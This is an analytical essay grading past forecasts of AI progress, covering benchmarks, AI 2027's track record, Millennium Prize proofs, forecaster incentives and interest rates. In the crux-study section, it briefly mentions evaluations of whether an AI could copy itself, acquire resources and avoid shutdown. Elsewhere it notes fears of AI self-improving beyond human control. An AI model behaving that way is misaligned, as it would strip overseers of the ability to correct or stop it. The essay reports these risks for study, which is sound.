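Forecasters predicted AI progress much more accurately when they looked only a year ahead. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey they ran with the publication AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. The 421 respondents, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

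| Question | Value given when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
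| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low for the end of 2025, and those made after it were slightly too high. The overall median fell between the two groups.

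Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, though only about a third of respondents gave a valid range. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Respondents often reasoned that revenue would double or triple, and the starting figure they saw was several months old. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

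These forecasters overestimated some changes and underestimated others. They predicted SWE-bench scores that were too high, partly because they knew that companies trained their models to do well on it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Their predictions for Cybench scores were too low. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publicising that their models were good at hacking.

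People who build explicit models of AI progress did well. Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third. Of the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen came 16th, and Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. But the AI Futures Project reports rankings only for staff who agreed to share their names. A person who correctly expected a fast year would also have done better on several questions at once, and one year is too short a record to tell forecasting skill from a lucky general outlook.

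### Benchmarks that arrived years early

LEAP's panelists started forecasting in mid-2025, when they could already see that AI was improving quickly. On the benchmarks whose results are known, they mostly predicted far slower progress than occurred.

At the end of 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years ahead of the median forecast.

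A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved one. Together they had solved three different problems, or 20%, and GPT-5.2 added only two more. This makes the leap less dramatic. But the panelists were forecasting the best single score, and a forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems.

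In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he had forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above what most experts and superforecasters expected. He reports a score of 53% for the end of 2025, though possibly on a different set of problems, since the test's problems change. On FrontierMath, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

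Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, and most forecasters expected less. But AI Digest's respondents, answering more than half a year earlier, had expected 40% by the end of 2025. They were more junior than LEAP's experts and did better on this test. Many of them also expected AGI soon and followed AI closely, so their success may reflect attention to recent trends, or a lucky outlook, more than years spent in the field.

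The median expert's spring 2026 forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon by the end of the year was soon out of date too. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey had closed, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours. METR's tasks are now too easy to measure newer AI reliably, so the published record could end the year near 3.1 hours. The panel would then look accurate only because METR could not reliably measure longer horizons.

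In 2025 the institute found that when LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected more progress. But in spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. If the superforecasters are right, the experts will have lost the one advantage they had in the 2022 tournament.

### The forecast for mathematics

The largest known error concerns mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in about 2054. One example of such a problem was any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved one of the remaining six. Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Has Solved One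 of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in three dimensions. A computer checked the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed ten weeks later.

The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years, but it took 21 months. Someone who gives an event the same chance of happening every year, and a 50% chance within 30 years, gives it only about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. A researcher who reasoned this way should have been very surprised, though the survey's respondents were surely less certain as a group than this calculation implies.

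Other forecasters were closer but still late. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so its date was bound to be later. Todd himself gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

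Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did expect it. He predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Knowing mathematics was not much help either. After an AI proved the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that version proved in his lifetime.

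Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. The second reason is a belief about how AI works, and many sceptics shared it. Todd's more general mistake was to treat the fast progress of 2024 as possibly temporary, so his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible at the time, because short bursts of progress often end and a forecaster who always extends the most recent trend will sometimes be badly wrong.

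The error also looks odd because the same survey's date for HLMI was 2042, 12 years before its date for a major mathematical result. Machines that do every task better than people would also do mathematical research better. Researchers probably answered the two questions separately, as they seem to have done with the questions about tasks and occupations, though they might have thought that such problems would take even superhuman mathematicians years to solve.

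### Company leaders

Todd concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

He has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so he had a reason to find that the hype was nearly right. He also chose which forecasts to compare. Some are informal remarks about what would happen if trends continued, so he could grade them generously. But he includes his own failures, and the institute's figures support his ranking of experts above superforecasters on the 2022 questions.

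Judged strictly by their deadlines, famous people's predictions look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts that had come due by September 2026, of which four had failed:

- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
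- Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021

The only successful forecast was that AI would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Five forecasts is a small sample, and the ledger's editors look for the most attention-grabbing ones, which are probably bolder than average. They also count a forecast that comes true a few months late as the same failure as one that never comes true. So their list is compatible with Todd's rule, at least for the forecasts that were only somewhat early. But the difference between a typical error of one year and one of twenty matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to trust a leader who expects AGI in 2027.

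Hinton's case shows that a leading expert can understand the technology and still get the forecast wrong. In 2016 he said that within five years computers would read scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. He now calls this "way early", in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He gives two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and spent all day reading scans, while most radiologists do much more than that. This is an example of what Kahneman and Klein describe as fractionated expertise, because the forecast depended on knowledge of hospitals as well as neural networks, and Hinton knew very little about hospitals.

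### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it describes events month by month and gives numbers for many of them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, calculates a pace for each number. A pace of 50% means that the real world has moved half as fast as the scenario. The paper puts the overall pace at about 65%.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, while its revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 66% of the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

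The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the predictions were averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) repeated the exercise and estimated a pace of 70% to 90%. By then revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the update also dropped the oldest predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress on SWE-bench had been so slow, so some of the apparent improvement may come from leaving them out.

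They say their biggest numerical error was predicting that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue. AI was also speeding up research at AI companies less than the scenario said, mainly because they now think AI was helping less when they wrote the scenario than they assumed at the time. As far as they can tell, China's government has not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

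Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, which seems fair for 2025 and 2026. It overestimated the pace of progress by less than many experts underestimated it, although most commentators had thought the scenario wildly fast. But those two years were the less controversial part of the scenario, which became famous for what happens in 2027, once AI takes over AI research. Its accuracy about revenue and time horizons doesn't test that step.

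Kokotajlo uses the grades to forecast when AI will automate coding. If the real world keeps moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, he expects this in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. His forecast assumes that the untested part of the scenario will run late by the same proportion as the tested part, although the untested part depends on a different mechanism.

The forecasters' judgments of their own forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland thought his 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the December 2028 that the group's model had given. By November, METR's report on Anthropic had led him and his colleagues to expect an AI even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from the report,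 so outsiders can't check the estimate that changed their forecast.

### Older predictions of human-level AI

Critics of expert forecasts often cite older research. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who says that surveys of AI experts "don’t have a good track record", and cites 2012 research that found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's. That research appears to be Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 dated predictions, whose comparison of experts with other people depended on the sorting error that Grace found.

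Even without that error, the study could not have shown that experts and the public were equally accurate about when human-level AI would arrive, because it hadn't arrived. The study could only count the predicted dates that had already passed and check whether the rest were converging. The early predictions that failed all gave dates that were too soon, whereas the usual error since 2022 has been to underestimate the pace of progress. Someone who had learned from the first fifty years of AI forecasting to distrust early dates would have done badly at forecasting nearly every benchmark in the last four years.

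### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

The data we have don't support the conclusion that the people who have been most accurate so far are also right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on benchmarks related to AI research, with an average of 0.059 against −0.014, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction or other long-term disasters.

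Neither comparison is a thorough test. Nine in ten of the AI Digest respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so few of them thought it was a century away, and the tournament result concerns risk rather than dates. Still, there is good reason to expect such results, because people can agree about where benchmark scores are going and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil's dates were later largely because Erdil thought benchmarks were a poor guide to what AI can do in the economy.

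Forecasters who expected rapid gains on benchmarks were right, and so were the many who expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI has improved as fast as its enthusiasts said and finds the lack of disruption "even more puzzling" for that reason. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than nearly everybody expected. Even proving the Riemann hypothesis does not settle which group is right, since models might, as *Understanding AI* suggests, solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

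No single correction can make up for expert forecasts that have run late in the past. Researchers in one survey expected a major mathematical proof to take about 17 times as long as it took. The same survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 17 years away. Dividing that by 17 would have predicted HLMI by the end of 2025, and it did not arrive then. On SWE-bench, forecasts were too early, so the correction would have had to push them later. The size of the error depends on the question, and nobody knows which past question AGI most resembles.

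Giving more weight to the more accurate group doesn't change the forecast much either. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. Weighting the experts three to one, roughly their lead in accuracy on the AI questions, gives 7%, and ignoring the superforecasters gives 9%. Anyone who now thinks the chance is much higher has to argue from evidence about AI itself that both groups were wrong in 2022.

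## Whether money, selection and deference shape the stated dates

Past accuracy isn't enough to decide whose AGI date to trust, so people often judge forecasters by who pays them, why they entered the field and whose opinion they copied. Each of these can change a forecaster's date without any new evidence about machine learning.

### What people gain from a date

As Taylor argued in 2019, predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps to raise money, and company leaders now raise far more than they did then. Academics may have the opposite incentive, because a professor who wrongly predicts AGI by 2030 looks foolish, but professors are seldom held to account for saying it is decades away.

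A motive to say something doesn't show it to be false. If a leader would predict AGI by 2030 whatever the evidence, the prediction should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate. If the incentive only partly explains the prediction, the prediction is weak evidence that AGI will arrive by then. Suppose a listener puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30%, and thinks a leader has a 90% chance of predicting it if AGI will arrive by then and an 80% chance if it won't. Hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate to about 33%.

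In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and other AI companies signed a statement that is hard to explain as salesmanship. Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, fear that AI will start improving itself faster than anyone can understand or control.

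People who only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to ask governments for a way to slow it down. Most signatories are employees who don't raise money themselves, and they could lose out if governments ever slowed their employers down. So the statement is good evidence that many insiders believe what they say about rapid progress.

The statement doesn't rule out the sales explanation, though. It asks for tools, not a pause, so the companies haven't had to give anything up yet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A company that warns a government that its product may soon improve itself is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Some signatories cautioned that the eventual rules could favour a few large AI companies over smaller ones, which would help many of their own employers. The passages Shivam quotes also give no date for AGI, and they say it is hard to predict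 how much automated research will speed up progress.

### Who chooses to work on AGI

Even sincere insiders may be unrepresentative, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it or trying to make it safe. A commenter on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) likened this to asking string theorists whether string theory is true. They know the most about it, but few would have entered the field if they had doubted it. The commenter also cited a survey of philosophers in which 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents.

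The 2023 AI Impacts survey allows a rough estimate of how large this effect could be for AGI. The median researcher thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become 50% likely in 20 years, and researchers' answers had a standard deviation of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that only the half with the nearest dates went to work on AGI. The median of that half is the 25th percentile of the whole group, which is 0.67 standard deviations below the middle:

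20 × e^(−0.67 × 0.95) ≈ 11 years

Selection alone could therefore nearly halve the expected wait, even if people working on AGI knew no more than anyone else and never exaggerated. The real effect is probably smaller, because people also choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues and the work itself. Some of the gap between insiders and outsiders could come from what insiders learn on the job.

Surveys of conference authors have the opposite problem, since they reach few staff at the leading companies. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers they invited responded at similar rates. When they added four publication venues to the original two in 2023, authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original ones. These checks give some reassurance that the respondents represent the people invited, but they can't show what unpublished company staff would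 have answered.

The missing staff probably make little difference to the survey's median date. If they had been a tenth of all respondents and had given HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, when everyone else gave 50%, the combined chance would have been 54% (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%), and the median would have been about two years earlier. Their absence matters much more to someone who thinks that company staff know more than other researchers and that their forecasts should therefore get extra weight.

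### Who copies whom

Clarke suspected that few people who quoted a date had thought about it independently, and that all their knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. Someone who hears "2040" from five friends may think the date is well supported, even if all five got it from one report.

Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked 91 readers of two online forums where people discuss AI risk whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They most often named Ajeya Cotra or their own "inside view", meaning a judgment they had formed independently. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

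The respondents were volunteers. One reader pointed out that some may have claimed an inside view because it sounds impressive, and Clarke suspected that some of the less popular experts were deferring to the popular ones. Either would make the survey understate how much people deferred to others.

Anyone who adopted Cotra's date also adopted her error about algorithmic progress, and agreement among her followers could not reveal it. A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then *n* forecasts are worth as much as this many independent ones:

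n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between forecasters were 0.5, Clarke's 91 respondents would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters, and adding thousands more people would not raise that number above two.

Copying can also spread good information. Another commenter on Clarke's 2022 essay recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to reach some milestone very soon. They said smart people they trusted had told them so, and the commenter traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning behind the forecast, but AI reached the milestone about a year later.

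Public revisions to forecasts offer another way to look for copying. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks when 15 forecasters expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasters include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Amodei, Hassabis and the Metaculus community. Most of the dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, while several others moved later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

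Some of this could be copying, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen work together, and Kokotajlo has deferred to both Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who is also in the tracker. But shared evidence explains the change of direction better. In 2026, forecasters moved their dates earlier, and FutureSearch links this to rapid progress at Anthropic, which everyone could see. In 2025, forecasters outside Kokotajlo's circle, such as the Metaculus crowd, had also moved their dates later. So had Amodei, although a later date did nothing to help Anthropic raise money.

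If forecasters were copying one another, followers should have changed their forecasts shortly after the people they follow. The tracker can't show whether this happened, because it rounds the time each forecast was made to one of four points. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a companion post, adds that the forecasters define AGI differently and that some of the uncertainty ranges are guesses. Even without copying, 15 people reacting separately to the same news provide little more evidence than the news itself.

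FutureSearch also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2032 and expects to say 50% next month should say 50% now. The FutureSearch author had a feeling about which way the next revision would go, which suggests the published dates lagged behind the author's beliefs.

In a comment on *Broad timelines*, one forecaster tries to avoid "deference cascades" by publishing probabilities closer to an independent view. Taking other people's opinions into account would make this forecaster's median somewhat later. But the independent view is hard to separate from those opinions, because it came from talking to many people.

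### What interest rates imply

People who expect AGI soon ought to handle their money differently, whatever they say in public. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used interest rates to infer what investors believe. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years, or expects AI to have killed everyone by then, has little reason to save today. If many investors thought either outcome likely, they would save less and borrow more, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise. Real rates on 30-to-50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly wrong about it.

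How much rates should rise depends on the length of the loan. Suppose there is a chance *p* that, before a bond pays out in *h* years, AI will have made the payment worthless to its owner through either vast wealth or extinction. If nothing else changes, standard theory implies that investors will demand about this much extra interest each year:

−ln(1 − p) ÷ h

| Chance that AI makes the payment worthless | Extra interest on a 10-year bond | Extra interest on a 30-year bond |
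|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets did not expect growth of around 30% a year within five or ten years, and perhaps not within twenty. He called this a "simple gut check" and said that even 5% growth, about twice the present rate, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

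The table supports Halperin's conclusion about the next ten years, since an interest rate seven percentage points higher would be obvious. The 30-year rate is harder to interpret, because we don't know what it would be without AI. If the rate without AI would be 1%, the actual rate of 2.75% implies about a 41% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. If it would be 2.5%, the implied chance is only 7%.

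Critics doubt that expected growth must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new products, such as a cure for ageing, money may be more useful in the future than now, so people would want to save more. People who fear a disaster might also keep saving in case they survive.

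Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that people who are richer when AI arrives will control more of its labour. In that model, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a 2026 model, Maresca finds that AI could speed up growth and still lower the rate on safe bonds, because the gains go to people who own riskier assets.

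Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined long-term interest rates on US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls mostly came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier. Rates changed little around the other 13, after which the date moved later.

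Under the standard theory, investors must have responded to good news about AI by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, and it is hard to believe that investors watching AI improve rapidly lowered their expectations that much.

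Other economists have suggested that AI makes rich people richer, and that the rich put most of their gains into safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that falling rates may be a sign of optimism, because faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't change around the releases, which counts against this explanation. The pattern also depends on fairly few releases, and it is no longer statistically significant when certain sets of two or three are left out. A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that rates fell around releases of models whose weights the developer kept private, but rose when developers published the weights.

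The general rise in interest rates since 2020 isn't clear evidence that investors expect AGI either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found that estimates of the long-run real rate rose by about one percentage point overall but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. Their method would miss investors who changed their minds gradually between releases. Still, economists can't use interest rates to date AGI's arrival while they disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower rates.

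### What spending on AI implies

Companies are also betting directly on AI by building data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies plan to raise it to about $755 billion in 2026, equal to 2.4% of US GDP.

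Wachter and Wachter treat this spending as a forecast. If the companies expect at least to break even, they must expect the AI sector to become about 2.7 times as productive. That would add about 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, or a little over one point a year. This would be a large boost from a single technology, but far from the explosive growth people associate with AGI.

They also describe scenarios with up to 58 points of extra growth by 2030. To get these, they assume a 50% chance of another equally large jump in productivity in each of two years. They chose this assumption to make the scenarios match the range of the industry's own forecasts, so the higher figures are not an independent check on what company leaders predict.

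The same model weakens the argument from interest rates. In it, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the interest rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a point, because investors are so unsure about growth that they still want safe savings. Investors could therefore expect fast growth even when rates are low, though 7% is much less than the 30% Halperin had in mind.

Sarma and colleagues count investment as useful evidence because investors who are wrong lose money. But Dubach (2026), in *AI Capex Arms Race*, argues that companies keep investing even when the returns are uncertain because they fear falling behind competitors. Share prices are also hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that people may buy AI shares as insurance against AI making them poorer, which could be sensible even for someone who thinks AGI has only a 10% chance of taking their job.

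Data centres can also be profitable without AGI if enough customers buy ordinary AI services. A company that expects AGI in 2028 might therefore order as many chips this year as one that expects only a better coding assistant.

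## Tests that could separate the views, and what they have shown

Knowing why someone might favour an early or a late date doesn't tell us whether the date is right. People who disagree can try to persuade each other, or agree in advance on an observation that would count against one of their views. Researchers have organised exercises of both kinds, though mostly about how dangerous AI is rather than when AGI will arrive.

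### What months of argument changed

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament read each other's forecasts and argued about them for months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Sarma and colleagues take the lasting gap as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events.

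The tournament covered many subjects, so its participants may not have spent long enough on AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

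Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. It suggests that the groups disagreed largely about speed, although the thousand-year question also covered milder disasters.

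If each side had based its estimate on a detailed model of the next few years, the sides should have found more near-term results on which their models differed. Background assumptions, such as how quickly the world tends to change and who has to prove their case, seem to have mattered more. The study didn't cover how anyone arrived at their AGI date, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines.

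Some arithmetic shows why good cruxes are hard to find. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose one person gives AGI a 60% chance by 2032 and another gives it 10%. They consider whether AI will be able to do month-long software projects by the end of 2027. The numbers are invented, but both people are consistent in each row:

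| Chance they give the milestone | Their AGI forecasts if it happens | Their AGI forecasts if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | 80% and 15%, a gap of 65 points | 40% and 5%, a gap of 35 points |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points | 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 points |

If two forecasters' probabilities for AGI differ by 50 points, but they agree on how likely a milestone is, the gap will still average 50 points after they learn whether it was reached. If they disagree about the milestone, either result brings them closer. So two people who expect the same benchmark scores next year can't expect those scores to settle their argument about AGI, even if both have reasoned carefully.

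### What each side says would change its mind

Sarma and colleagues identify a "capability crux", which is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI. They think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting systems to get better scores, so the evidence will separate the two views only if it shows whether the systems also improve at solving problems unlike anything in the training data, reasoning about cause and effect, and completing long tasks with many steps.

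The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence that it does, at least where a computer can check the answer. But the RAND paper doesn't set a passing score or a deadline, and it concedes that nobody knows how to design a test that reliably distinguishes generalisation from interpolation between known examples. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore each claim that the same proof supported their side.

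Some sceptics hold the stronger view that current systems fall short of AGI and couldn't invent the design that would replace them. This view is easier to test in public. In the "nanogpt speedrun", people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips, and some of the winning methods have been used in very large models. METR (2026) noted that by April, the leaderboard credited AI agents with four recent contributions. However, the ideas may already have been in those agents' training data, and finding a faster way to train an existing kind of model doesn't show that agents could invent a new kind.

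RAND's "takeoff crux" is about how fast AI will progress once it can do research. Some people expect a feedback loop to produce years of progress in months. Others expect the pace to pick up over several years, with each step visible from outside. A third group thinks a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence, because chips, data or new ideas will run short. All three groups can accept that AI speeds up research somewhat at first, so we can't tell which is right from a modest speedup.

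The debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026 produced a more testable disagreement. Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which conflicts with the forecasts of people who think one is likely. If another forecaster gave it 80%, either outcome would be four times as probable under one forecast as under the other. A listener who began by trusting the two equally should end up about 80% confident in whoever turned out to be closer.

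Erdil's own forecast, though fairly late, also depends on whether an explosion happens in the next two years. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040, and if an explosion would lead to it by then, 20 of those 50 points depend on the explosion. If 2029 begins without one, the chance of full automation by 2040 would fall to (50 − 20) ÷ 80, or 37.5%, and Erdil's median would have to move later.

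### Patel's change of mind

Patel's work as an interviewer left a record of what he thought before he changed his forecast. In about mid-2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. That implies about a 28% chance by the end of 2030, if he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hadn't arrived already. In February 2026 he was still pressing Dario Amodei about continual learning. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* calls him "remarkably obsessed" with the subject.

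In the introduction to *Terence Tao*, a March interview with the mathematician, Patel pointed out that it can take decades or longer to find out whether a scientific idea is correct. Copernicus was right that the planets circle the sun, but his model at first predicted their positions less accurately than the old one did. This was an argument against expecting science to speed up as fast as mathematics.

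In June, Patel came close to stating a test in advance. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalled asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson had said it would be just another benchmark, and Patel now agreed. Patel then asked whether an AI that solved a Millennium Prize Problem might still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. He also said that progress in mathematics would show what was coming in other fields.

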